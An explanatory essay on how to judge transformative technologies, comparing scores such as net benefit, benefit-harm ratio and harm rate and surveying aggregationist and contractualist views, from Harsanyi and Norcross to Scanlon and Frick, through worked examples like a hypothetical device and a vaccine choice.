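# Judging transformative technologies by net benefit or by harm done

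## Ratios, differences and counts: ways of scoring a technology

A transformative technology is one that changes how a large part of a society lives or works. Examples include synthetic fertilizer, the automobile, modern medicines and, more recently, general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can be used for a wide and open-ended range of tasks, both helpful and harmful. These technologies tend to save or improve a great many lives, but they also kill people through accidents, side effects, pollution or deliberate misuse.

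Both economics and moral philosophy bear on how to judge transformative technologies. Government analysts have weighed the benefits of dams, roads and regulations against their costs since the 1930s, and philosophers disagree about whether gains to some people can make up for the deaths of others. One can judge a technology by the balance of its benefits over its harms, by the harms alone, or by how the harms come about and who suffers them. Judging by the balance or by the amount of harm requires a score, and the available scores give conflicting results more often than one might expect.

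### Four scores and three technologies

*Net benefit* is total benefit minus total harm, both measured in the same unit, such as lives, life-years or money. The *benefit-harm ratio* is total benefit divided by total harm. The *harm count* is the number of people killed or injured, regardless of the benefits, and the *harm rate* is harm per unit of use, such as per user, per mile or per dose.

Suppose technology A saves a million people and kills 100,000, B saves 1,000 and kills 10, and C saves 10 and kills 5. A has a billion users, while B and C have 10,000 each.

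| | Lives saved | Harm count (deaths) | Net benefit (lives) | Benefit-harm ratio | Harm rate (deaths per 10,000 users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 100 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Each score gives a different order. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C by net benefit; B, A, C by ratio; C, B, A by harm count, lowest first; and A, C, B by harm rate.

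Most of the disagreement comes from scale. Doubling everything a technology does, good and bad, doubles its net benefit and its harm count but leaves its ratio unchanged. If a society can have only one of A and B, and picks B for its better ratio, it gives up a net 899,010 lives. For this reason, *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, a standard textbook (Boardman, Greenberg, Vining and colleagues, 2018), recommends ranking policies by net benefit. In its example, one project costs $1 million and returns $10 million, while another costs $10 million and returns $30 million. The smaller project has the better ratio (10 against 3), but the larger one leaves society $20 million better off instead of $9 million. Where projects do not affect one another and nothing limits how many a government can adopt, the textbook recommends adopting every project with a positive net benefit, which would include A, B and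 C.

The ratio carries some information that net benefit lacks, which matters when something is scarce. When Boardman and colleagues cap total spending at $10 million, the best choice changes from the single large project to a bundle of smaller ones that costs $8 million and nets $23 million. The ratio can matter in the same way when deaths are what must be limited. If engineers could repeat B ten thousand times in different places, the copies would kill 100,000 people, exactly as many as A, and save ten million. A high ratio on a small scale is therefore a reason to ask whether the technology can be scaled up, but a poor reason to prefer it at its current size.

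The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of score. C saves ten people and kills five, so its net benefit is five lives. But if the ten each have five years left to live and the five would each have had fifty, C gains 50 life-years and loses 250, and its net benefit is minus 200 life-years.

Harm rates have a similar weakness, since someone has to choose what to divide by. Laird's article on risk and occupational health gives the example of American coal mining, where deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 in 1950 to 1.81 in 1970. It quotes Crouch and Wilson, who thought deaths per million tons the better measure for a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per thousand workers more relevant for a labor leader. If each miner comes to dig much more coal, the rate per ton can fall while the rate per miner rises.

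The bare harm count is a poor basis for decisions, because a technology that nobody uses scores perfectly, but it is more useful as information. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) told its analysts to report a regulation's benefits first in natural units, such as premature deaths avoided per year, and only then in dollars, so that readers could see the physical scope of its effects. Harms can be reported the same way. "Net benefit 900,000" and "a million saved, 100,000 killed" describe the same technology, but readers can learn only from the second that anyone died.

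### Why ratios are fragile

A second objection to ratios, unrelated to scale, is that they depend on whether an analyst counts an averted harm as a benefit or as a reduction in harm. Suppose a drug prevents 100 deaths and would cause 20 if doctors prescribed it without monitoring patients, and that monitoring averts 10 of those 20. If the analyst counts the 10 averted deaths as a benefit of the treatment program, it prevents 110 deaths and causes 20, a ratio of 5.5. If the analyst subtracts them from the harm instead, the figures are 100 and 10, a ratio of 10. The actual outcomes are the same under both methods, and so is the difference between benefit and harm, which is 90 deaths.

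The general form is short. Let *b* be the benefit, *h* the harm before any precaution, and *x* the part of the harm that the precaution averts. The two ways of keeping the books give

(*b* + *x*) / *h* and *b* / (*h* − *x*),

while net benefit is *b* + *x* − *h* under both. Whenever net benefit is positive, the second ratio is the larger, and the gap widens as *x* approaches *h*. If monitoring averted 19 of the 20 deaths, the ratio would be 5.95 by one method and 100 by the other, with a net benefit of 99 in each case.

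Boardman and colleagues make the same point with money. They describe a $10 million project whose $30 million in benefits might be a $40 million gain to one group minus a $10 million loss to another. Counting the loss as a cost, rather than subtracting it from the benefits, cuts the ratio from 3 to 2 but leaves net benefit at $20 million. They conclude that such ratios are "subject to manipulation". *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, gives a carbon example. Where some options raise emissions and others lower them, an analyst may count the reductions as benefits or the increases as costs, and the choice changes the ratio but not the net value.

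In *Benefits and Costs, Winners and Losers*, written in the 1970s about a proposed dam on the Delaware River at Tocks Island, Bradford and Feiveson considered a project that gives work to the unemployed. Those jobs could be counted as a benefit or as a negative cost, a choice they thought "somewhat arbitrary". US federal rules therefore required agencies to count them as a benefit, which yields the lower ratio of benefits to costs.

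The ratio can still be used to test whether net benefit is positive. Rebooking an item cannot move a ratio from one side of 1 to the other, because both versions exceed 1 exactly when net benefit is positive. Congress used the ratio of water projects mainly as a filter of this kind. According to Bradford and Feiveson, it would not consider a project below 1 and paid little attention to the figure once it was "comfortably" above. But rebooking can change how far above 1 a ratio is, so it can move a project across any other threshold. The UK government now tells its analysts not to reject proposals for falling below a set ratio such as two, mainly because a ratio leaves out whatever nobody can put a price on, so even a proposal below 1 may be worth having. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios among the problems that the new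 edition had to correct.

Net benefit stays the same whether analysts count an item as a cost or as a reduction in benefits, but it depends as much as the ratio does on the assumptions behind the totals. The Tocks dam, for example, would have cost about $400 million at the start and brought in roughly $29 million of benefits a year for a century. Analysts spread the initial cost over the years using a discount rate, the rate at which they mark down future money against present money. At the 3⅛ percent rate that Congress had fixed for the project, the yearly cost was $18.3 million and the dam had a net benefit of $10.7 million a year. At 6⅞ percent, the yearly cost was $32.7 million and the dam lost $3.7 million a year.

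### Compared with what, and for whom

The most important of those assumptions is often the *baseline*, the situation without the technology against which one measures its benefits and harms. The monitored drug prevents 100 deaths and causes 10, so compared with no treatment its net benefit is 90 and its ratio of benefit to harm is 10. If an older drug would have prevented 85 deaths and caused 2, the new drug prevents only 15 more deaths than the old one and causes 8 more, which gives a net benefit of 7 and a ratio of about 1.9. A manufacturer and a critic could therefore cite different figures for the same drug without either making an error.

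The usual baseline for a new proposal is the status quo. The UK government calls this "business as usual", the outcome to expect if current arrangements continue, and requires analysts to keep it in the comparison to the end. This baseline is less helpful for a technology already in wide use, because the status quo includes the technology. Analysts then have to imagine a world without it, and the benefit they find depends on which world they imagine. For cars, it could be a country that never had them and built its towns differently, a country that gave them up tomorrow and was left with its existing towns, or a country that had put its money into railways instead.

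Scoring a technology also requires deciding whose gains and losses to include, which economists call standing. Boardman and colleagues note that most analysts count the people of one nation, while an analyst at the United Nations might well count everyone. A technology that helps its users at home but poisons a river in the country next door can show a net benefit when only the home nation is counted and a net loss when both countries are. The more recent edition of the American guidelines, EPA (2024), advises settling scope and baseline early, since they can have "a profound impact on analytic outcomes".

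### What exactly is under judgment

People who argue about whether a technology was "worth it" are sometimes judging different things. Some are judging the invention, by whether the world is better for having it. Others are judging the inventor, by what he or she knew, intended and could have foreseen. Still others are judging one particular use, such as a single prescription or a single drive home from a bar, or the rules under which use continues, such as speed limits, licensing, monitoring and liability. A verdict on an invention can differ greatly from a verdict on its inventor. For example, the German chemist Fritz Haber, whose work made synthetic fertilizer possible, also directed the use of poison gas in the First World War.

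The scores apply most naturally to inventions and to rules, but an invention's score may not settle how a rule about it would score. Boardman and colleagues distinguish judging afterwards whether a project was a good idea from judging midway whether continuing is a good idea. Only the first counts money already spent. One Canadian review panel recommended decommissioning a newly completed dam because the future environmental costs of using it would exceed the future benefits. Conversely, it may be foolish to withdraw an invention now even if the world would have done better without it.

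Judging a rule requires a narrower comparison than judging an invention. For the drug that prevents 100 deaths, whether doctors should monitor patients depends on the 10 deaths that monitoring averts and on what monitoring costs. The drug saves the 100 lives with or without monitoring, so they don't affect the decision. A technology's benefits, however large, don't justify a harm that a cheap precaution would remove without reducing those benefits. American regulatory practice includes this kind of comparison. EPA analysts had to compare a proposed rule with at least one stricter and one looser alternative and report the added benefits and costs of each step up in strictness.

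### A device with ten million users

None of the four scores records who gets the benefit and who bears the harm. Bradford and Feiveson found that the accounts of the Tocks dam covered the people of the valley in a single line, $93.5 million for "lands and damages". Many residents saw the harm as the loss of their homes and the breakup of their community, and some would not have sold at any price the government thought reasonable.

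We can test moral views on this point with two versions of a simple case that have the same total benefit and number of deaths. A device gives each of its 10 million users a benefit worth $150 a year and kills 100 people a year. Nobody can tell in advance who will die. In the first version, all of the dead are users. In the second, 50 are users and 50 are bystanders, who never use the device and get nothing from it.

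The total benefit is $1.5 billion a year in both versions, or $15 million for each death. Computing a net benefit requires putting a dollar value on the deaths. Regulators do this with the value of a statistical life, a money value for preventing one expected death. Whatever that value is, both versions have the same net benefit, ratio, harm count and harm rate (one death a year for every 100,000 users). They differ in who bears the risk. In version two, a user's yearly risk of dying falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, but a group of people who had faced no risk now face one without receiving the $150 benefit.

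Four positions differ on whether that change matters. The first, *aggregation*, adds the gains and losses of different people into one total, which can outweigh any individual's loss, and the device is acceptable if the total is favorable enough. The second compares people one by one. In its best-known form, the *contractualism* of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and small benefits to millions do not combine into one large claim against that person. The third holds that people have rights against being put at risk, so anyone who imposes a risk on them needs a justification beyond the benefit to others. The fourth distinguishes causing a death from failing to prevent one, and both from supplying the means by which someone else freely kills. On this view, one life saved is not enough to offset one life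 taken.

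## The case for adding up benefits and harms

Of the four positions, aggregation fits most naturally with scoring technologies by net benefit. Its oldest form is utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness, counting everyone's equally, and that the right act brings about that outcome. People who reject aggregation need to explain why it is worse for a technology to kill a thousand strangers than one, since none of the thousand loses more than the one does.

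Still, it is a large assumption that different people's happiness can be added up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took this assumption for granted. The economist John Harsanyi tried to prove it.

### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi sketched one argument in a few lines in 1953 and added another in 1955, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) recount in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*. The 1953 argument asks what a person would choose for a society without knowing which member of it he or she would be. This observer has an equal chance of being anyone, complete with that person's tastes. A rational chooser, on the standard theory, picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability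 and then summed. If there are *n* people, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected utility is

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*,

the average utility of the society. As long as the population is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum.

If the device with ten million users kills 100 people a year in a society of 20 million, the observer has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the benefit and a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of being killed by the device. These chances are the same whether all the dead are users or half are bystanders, so an observer who cares only about the chances has no reason to prefer either case.

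Harsanyi's 1955 argument does not use the imaginary observer. He assumed that expected utility theory applies both to each person's good and to the overall good. He also assumed a principle now called ex ante Pareto, under which a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone.

Suppose that Ann and Bob both need a treatment and a coin decides who gets it. Under one arrangement, heads means both get it and tails means neither does. Under the other, heads means only Ann gets it and tails means only Bob does. Each has a 50% chance either way, so by ex ante Pareto the arrangements are equally good. If *V* is moral value,

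½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(Ann only) + ½*V*(Bob only).

Setting the value of helping neither at zero leaves *V*(both) = *V*(Ann only) + *V*(Bob only), so the value of helping two people is the sum of the values of helping each. If it also makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being, everyone's utility goes on the same scale.

An egalitarian might object to the coin toss step, because the first arrangement guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equal while the second guarantees that one of them loses out. Some theorists, including the legal scholar Matthew Adler, therefore accept the Pareto principle for known outcomes but not for uncertain ones. Amartya Sen objected separately that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum need not be amounts of well-being and could be, for example, the square roots of those amounts. Two people with 5 units each would then score about 4.5 together,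 while a pair with 10 and 0 would score about 3.2 despite having the same total well-being, so this kind of sum gives priority to the worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen but think that the theorem still matters, because it links attitudes about inequality with attitudes about risk. Anyone who adds up the square roots of people's well-being must also think that a person is better off with 5 units for certain than with a coin toss between 10 and nothing. Harsanyi's premises make a strong case for adding something up, but the case for plain utilitarianism also requires showing that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, which is not obvious.

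### Hypothetical compensation and the price of a risk

Government analysts cannot observe well-being directly, so they add up money instead. The usual justification is the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, versions of which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Requiring payment, or requiring that nobody lose, would let a single loser block almost any road or regulation. Defenders add that people who lose from one project often gain from the next, so that most come out ahead in the long run, though this defense works only if the losers are not the same people each time.

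This test is hard to apply to deaths, since no payment can compensate someone who has died. Economists therefore apply it to the risk of death, which people do accept in exchange for money. *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods* (Bognar, 2024) gives an example. If workers receive an extra $90 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 such workers receive a total of $9 million, and one of them can be expected to die. The *value of a statistical life* is then $9 million. The figure applies to small risks, typically between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, so it does not imply that any of those workers would accept $9 million to be killed.

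Suppose a statistical life is valued at $10 million. The 100 deaths from the device then cost $1 billion a year and the benefits are $1.5 billion, so the device passes with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. In version one, where only users die, each user faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, valued at $100, and receives a benefit of $150, so every user is $50 better off in advance. In version two, the risk to each user is valued at only $50, so the users gain $1 billion in total, while the bystanders bear risks valued at $500 million. The users could compensate the bystanders and keep $500 million, but the device passes by the same margin whether or not they do.

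The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value the device's net benefit falls to $80 million, and above $15 million its harms outweigh its benefits.

### Headaches and speed limits

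Many people doubt that small benefits could outweigh a death, however many people receive them. The philosopher Alastair Norcross addressed this doubt in *Comparing Harms* (1997) with an example often used against views like his. A vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. Norcross accepted that the killing would be permissible for some finite number of headaches.

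One of Norcross's arguments works by small steps. Many mild headaches can be worse than one sprained ankle, many sprained ankles can be worse than one broken ankle, and so on, up to a number of mutilations that is worse than a death. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then enough mild headaches are worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion, one must reject transitivity or one of the steps. The last step is the most likely one to reject, but that would make one death worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which he found hard to believe.

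Norcross's better-known argument concerns a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour. It would very probably save many American lives each year, and people would lose mostly convenience. Yet few think the government is obliged to impose it. Anyone who does think so faces the same question about limits of 40 and 30 miles per hour, and about banning private cars. Norcross concluded that most people already let enough convenience outweigh some deaths. If they reject the headache case, they need to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

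Norcross considered eight possible distinctions. One is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit. Norcross imagined a governor who knows that a handful of people have survived a disaster in New York and kills them all with a hydrogen bomb without finding out who they are; their anonymity does not excuse the killing. Another is that drivers choose to take the risk, but children and people who die from breathing exhaust do not. A third is that killing is worse than letting die. Norcross replied that if killing one person is as bad as letting 100 die, a proportionately larger number of headaches would still justify it. The distinction would block the argument only if killing one person were worse than letting any number die, but then it would be wrong to kill one person even to save everyone, including that person.

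This is a strong argument against people who think no amount of convenience can justify a death. It is weaker against people who think a risk is acceptable when each person who takes it can expect to benefit overall. Drivers on a fast road accept a small chance of death in return for time saved over their own lives, whereas the person who dies to spare others headaches gets no such benefit. Norcross's examples of children and exhaust show that this reasoning does not justify all road deaths, but it may justify many.

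In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross argued from two judgments about risk that he thought most people would share. The first is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. The second is that it is better for five million people to run that risk than to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches. Someone who compares individuals one at a time would reject the first judgment, because the person certain to die has a much stronger complaint in advance than any of the five million.

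### The next precaution, the next user

Setting a speed limit is a decision at the margin, so aggregationists should ask only how the limit would change the benefits and harms, as with monitoring the drug.

Suppose a guard on the device would cost $20 per user each year and prevent 40 of the 100 deaths. It would cost $200 million in total and prevent deaths valued at $400 million, so net benefit would rise from $500 million to $700 million. The device passes even without the guard, with a benefit-harm ratio of 1.5. An aggregationist should still condemn a manufacturer who omits the guard, because 40 people a year would die when preventing each death would cost only $5 million. Now suppose a second guard would cost $50 per user each year and prevent another 30 deaths. It would cost $500 million, or about $16.7 million per death prevented, which is more than the $10 million at which each death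 is valued. The aggregationist would reject the second guard and accept the 60 remaining deaths. Many people will find this the hardest part of the view to accept, but any limit on safety spending leaves some preventable deaths.

The ratio of total benefits to total harms is a poor guide to such choices. If two million more people used the original device, without guards, and each gained $110 at the same $100 risk, net benefit would rise by $20 million but the ratio would fall from 1.5 to about 1.43. If instead one million people who would gain only $60 each began to use it, net benefit would fall by $40 million and the ratio would be about 1.42. The ratio is therefore almost the same after a worthwhile expansion as after a harmful one.

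### Whose dollars count

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Bognar cites values of a statistical life of $9–11 million in the United States, $5.6 million in Canada, $3.5 million in Australia and $2.1–2.4 million in the United Kingdom. Some of that spread must come from differences in method rather than income, since Australians are more than a third as rich as Americans. The spread would still affect decisions. A device with the same risk and a benefit of only $50 per user would pass in Australia and the UK and fail in Canada and the US.

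The same thing can happen inside a country. In version two, suppose the bystanders earn half as much as the users and would pay half as much to avoid a given risk. If analysts use the bystanders' own valuation of $5 million per death, the 50 bystander deaths count as $250 million instead of $500 million. The device's net benefit rises to $750 million only because some of the people it kills are poorer. Regulators can avoid this by valuing every death the same, as the US Department of Transportation does, but the problem remains for other items, such as time saved, for which richer people will pay more.

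A more general remedy is to use *distributional weights*, which count a dollar for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person. A common formula is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^*η*,

where *η* sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With the users' income as the reference and *η* = 1, the bystanders' dollars count double, and their deaths cost $500 million again. With *η* = 2 they count four times, the deaths cost $1 billion, and the device's net benefit is zero. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends such weights as feasible for many federal agencies. Feasible or not, they require a judgment about *η* that can decide the result. Leaving them out is also a judgment, namely that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

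Adler's approach replaces dollars with estimates of each person's well-being, based on factors such as income, health and length of life. The analyst then ranks outcomes with a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into one score. The formula can be a plain sum, or it can give priority to the worse off. For example, if the score is the sum of the square roots of each person's well-being, raising someone from 4 units to 9 adds 1, while raising someone from 64 to 69 adds only about 0.3. If well-being is measured over a whole life, people who die young are among the worst off, so giving priority to the worse off gives their deaths extra weight.

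This deals with the complaint about distribution, but it has drawbacks. Analysts must compare different people's well-being on a numerical scale and choose how much priority to give the worse off. Because Adler does not accept ex ante Pareto for uncertain prospects, his method could also reject version one of the device, which every user would accept in advance. The method still adds up benefits and harms, so under the square-root formula, enough small gains to well-off people can outweigh a death.

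### Goods without prices

Some critics object to pricing lives at all. Steven Kelman (1981), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis: An Ethical Critique*, argued that the wages economists use to value life come from dangerous jobs, whose workers have few alternatives or an unusual taste for risk, so they understate what most people would want to be paid for taking the same risks. He also thought that citizens may want their government to value life more highly than they do in their own daily choices. And he feared that putting a price on some things makes them less precious, because part of their value is that they are not for sale.

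In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to Kelman, the economist Robert Solow suggested reading "willingness to pay" as "willingness to sacrifice". Money is only a convenient unit for what people give up, and choosing between hospital beds and preventive treatment means giving up some lives to save others. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission added that refusing to calculate can lead to deaths. If one program spends far more per life saved than another, moving money between them could save more people, but nobody will know that without working out the figures.

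Kelman knew the standard objection that a regulator who spends $1 billion to save 100 lives has in effect priced a life at $10 million or more. He replied that the regulator does not use this number to decide, and that it only describes the decision afterwards. This may be true of a single decision, but it does not answer the Commission economists, who were concerned with consistency across many decisions.

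Recent American policy illustrates another danger of leaving health benefits unpriced. In January 2026, Feldscher reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the money value of health gains when it sets pollution limits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimated the harm from the extra air pollution caused by repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits. Kelman hoped that officials would give unpriced lives more weight, but lives get no weight in a total that includes the costs to industry and omits the health gains.

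One of Kelman's points is a stronger objection to the calculation for the device. People usually demand far more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it. The bystanders in version two are already free of the risk, so the relevant figure is what they would demand to accept it. If they demanded more than $20 million per statistical life, twice the users' value, the users could no longer afford to compensate them and the device would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. An aggregationist can accept this correction, but then has to decide what people are entitled to before doing the sum.

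### Is contractualism a better tool?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some philosophers proposed judging lockdowns by contractualism instead of cost-benefit analysis. Bognar argues against this. In Scanlon's best-known case, the small losses of millions of football viewers do not outweigh one worker's severe pain. But many contractualists consider how many people are harmed when the harms are close enough in seriousness, a view called limited aggregation.

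Bognar imagines a choice between two policies. The lax policy exposes each old person to the risk of losing 5 units of well-being through death. The strict policy exposes each young person, of whom there are more, to a similar risk of losing 0.1 units a year for 49 years. That loss totals 4.9 units, though each year's share seems too minor to set against a death. Bognar argues that contractualists who choose the lax policy let trivial harms outweigh deaths, while those who choose the strict one impose a nearly equal burden on a larger number of people.

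Contractualists have a fairly good reply. They object to adding harms across different people, not within one life, so they can treat the young person's loss as a single burden of 4.9 and let the numbers count. Bognar thinks this is the same kind of adding they criticize, but the argument seems to show only that they must look at whole lives. It also doesn't help much with the device, because fifty years of use brings a user $7,500 in benefits, which is still minor next to a bystander's death.

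Bognar also objects on grounds of liberty. Stephen John and Emma Curran, who defend the contractualist approach, start from a strict universal lockdown in a pandemic, because anyone might infect anyone else. They then ask what would justify relaxing it. Bognar replies that the same reasoning would justify closing kindergartens for every cold, and that governments should start from the fewest restrictions and justify each addition. Cost-benefit analysis does not include this presumption against restrictions either, so he has policymakers add it afterwards, when they choose among the options with the best totals.

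Bognar is therefore defending a tool rather than a complete moral theory. The economist Tyler Cowen describes a similarly modest view, in which cost-benefit analysis summarizes a project's efficiency, which is one consideration among many. This view is easier to defend than the claim that the option with the largest net benefit is always right. But it also means that the device's $500 million net benefit may not settle whether killing 50 bystanders a year is acceptable.

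## The case against adding up: comparing people one by one

No one person receives the device's $500 million net benefit, which appears only when an analyst adds up the gains and losses of ten million people. Critics of aggregation object that utilitarians who do this treat everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to a single being, as Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation to gain ten more years of life, because the same person has the pain and the years. If a stranger gets the years instead, the person in pain gets nothing in return. Philosophers call this the *separateness of persons*. C. S. Lewis, quoted in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), observed that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody there has a toothache twice as bad.

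### Taurek's coin

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that six dying people need. One of them needs the whole supply to survive, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He reasoned that each person stands to lose the same thing, their own life, and that nobody stands to lose five lives.

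Few philosophers have followed Taurek. If two devices would kill different people, his view gives no reason to prefer the one that kills 50 to the one that kills 100. But his argument is hard to dismiss, because anyone who says that five deaths are worse than one has to say for whom they are worse.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism keeps Taurek's one-by-one comparisons but avoids the coin toss. In Scanlon's transmitter-room case, a technician called Jones has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can either free him now, which would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for about fifteen minutes, or wait until the match ends. Jones's objection to being left in agony is much stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing fifteen minutes of football, so the rescuers must free him now, however many people are watching.

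Scanlon did let numbers break ties. A rescuer who can save only one of two people might toss a coin. If the rescuer would still toss it when a third person could be saved along with the second, the third person's presence would make no difference, and that person could reasonably object to that. So Scanlon would give Taurek's drug to the five.

### Which claims are relevant?

A tie-breaker is no help when the harms are close but unequal. Someone who only ever compares individuals must spare one person two broken legs rather than spare a million people one broken leg each, an example from Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Limited aggregation, which lets numbers count only among harms of comparable seriousness, is meant to avoid this result without letting football outweigh agony. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have both defended it, and Francis sets out Voorhoeve's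 version in four steps:

1. Everyone whom a choice could spare from harm has a claim to help, as strong as the harm is serious.
2. Claims compete when nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest individual claim that competes with it. The chooser ignores irrelevant claims.
4. The chooser adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and satisfies the larger total.

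The viewers' claims drop out at step 3, however many viewers there are. The million broken legs stay in and win at step 4.

The main objection is that this test leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a lost hand is serious enough to be relevant to a death, and a broken finger is serious enough to be relevant to a lost hand, but a broken finger is not relevant to a death. A doctor can help only one of three groups: one person who will die, a thousand who will each lose a hand, or a billion who will each break a finger. Comparing the groups two at a time, the doctor should save the hands rather than the life, the fingers rather than the hands, and the life rather than the fingers, so the preferences go in a circle.

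With all three groups present, the test does give an answer. The fingers are irrelevant because they compete with a death, so the doctor saves the hands. But if a colleague then arrives and rescues the dying patient, the fingers become relevant and the doctor must save them instead of the hands, although nothing has changed for anyone in either group. A defender can say that which claims count depends on who else needs help. Norcross's argument from headaches to deaths assumes that "worse than" is transitive, and defenders of limited aggregation in effect give up transitivity for choices of this kind. I doubt that examples alone can settle whether this is worse than letting headaches outweigh a death.

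### Complaints before and after

In all these cases the chooser knows who will suffer what, but people who introduce a technology rarely do. Contractualists therefore have to decide which of two kinds of complaint to consider. An *ex ante complaint* is an objection to the risk a person faces in advance, discounted by the chance that the harm will never happen. An *ex post complaint* is an objection to the harm the person eventually suffers, without that discount.

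Whether the device should be permitted depends on which kind of complaint we compare. In version one, only users die. In advance, the $150 benefit is worth more to each user than avoiding a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against the device. By the end of the year, each of the 100 dead has lost a life, while the most that any survivor would have lost under a ban is $150. Compared one by one, the complaint of someone who died is far stronger, and it would still be stronger if the benefit were $1,500 or if there were a billion users. So people who compare ex ante complaints permit the device, and people who compare ex post complaints seem bound to forbid it.

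Scanlon at first took the ex post side but did not accept this consequence. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried discusses his example of building new transmission towers to improve television reception. Scanlon thought the project permissible if the workers agreed to the risk and the builders took adequate precautions, even though some workers would probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He thought a stricter principle would be "too confining". Yet the viewers' gain is no more serious than in the case of Jones. Fried thinks Scanlon must have been relying on the fact that Jones is already lying there, while nobody yet knows which workers will be hurt.

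### A million children

Scanlon later adopted the ex ante view, crediting an early version of an article by Johann Frick. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) describes a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one.

| | What a child faces | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Certain survival with one leg permanently paralyzed | No deaths, a million paralyzed legs |
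| Vaccine 2 | A 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the other children | About 1,000 deaths |
| Vaccine 3 | Complete protection for 999,000 children; certain death for 1,000 others, already identified by their genes | 1,000 deaths |

Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 *luckless* and those who die under Vaccine 3 *doomed*. An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 over the other two, because dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick would choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

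Rüger begins with a case in which only one child, Ann, is ill. He gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and if she died, they could truthfully say they had done what was best for her given what they knew. Rüger then adds a second child in the same position, then a third, and so on up to a million. No child's interests ever conflict with another's, so it is hard to see when the right choice would change. An ex post contractualist must say that it does change, because in a large enough group somebody is almost certain to die. The same argument cannot support Vaccine 3, because that vaccine was never in the interest of the doomed children.

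This reasoning could justify too much. A rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might also be in everyone's interest in advance, if the experiments led to enough cures. Frick deals with this through a *decomposition test*. When a policy consists of several voluntary actions, the people carrying it out must be able to justify each action to everyone affected at the time they do it. Drawing the names might pass, but strapping down an unwilling person who has lost the draw does not, because by then the procedure is clearly against that person's interests. Vaccine 2 passes because no doctor ever injects a child knowing that the risks to that child outweigh the likely benefits.

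The test would also restrict the device's manufacturer. Selling a product that will kill 100 unknown users may be justifiable to each of them. But if the manufacturer later discovers which 100 units are faulty, it cannot use the odds at the time of sale to justify not warning their owners.

### Ted and the New Yorkers

The ex ante view awkwardly gives only small complaints to *statistical victims*, people who will predictably be harmed but whom nobody can identify in advance, because each of them faces only a small risk. Frick discusses a trapped miner, whom he also calls Jones. The money for a rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, who faces certain death and so has a stronger complaint than any of the others. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and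 Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring Jones. He thinks that once enough lives are at stake, the loss of life becomes a reason in its own right, one that contractualism does not supply.

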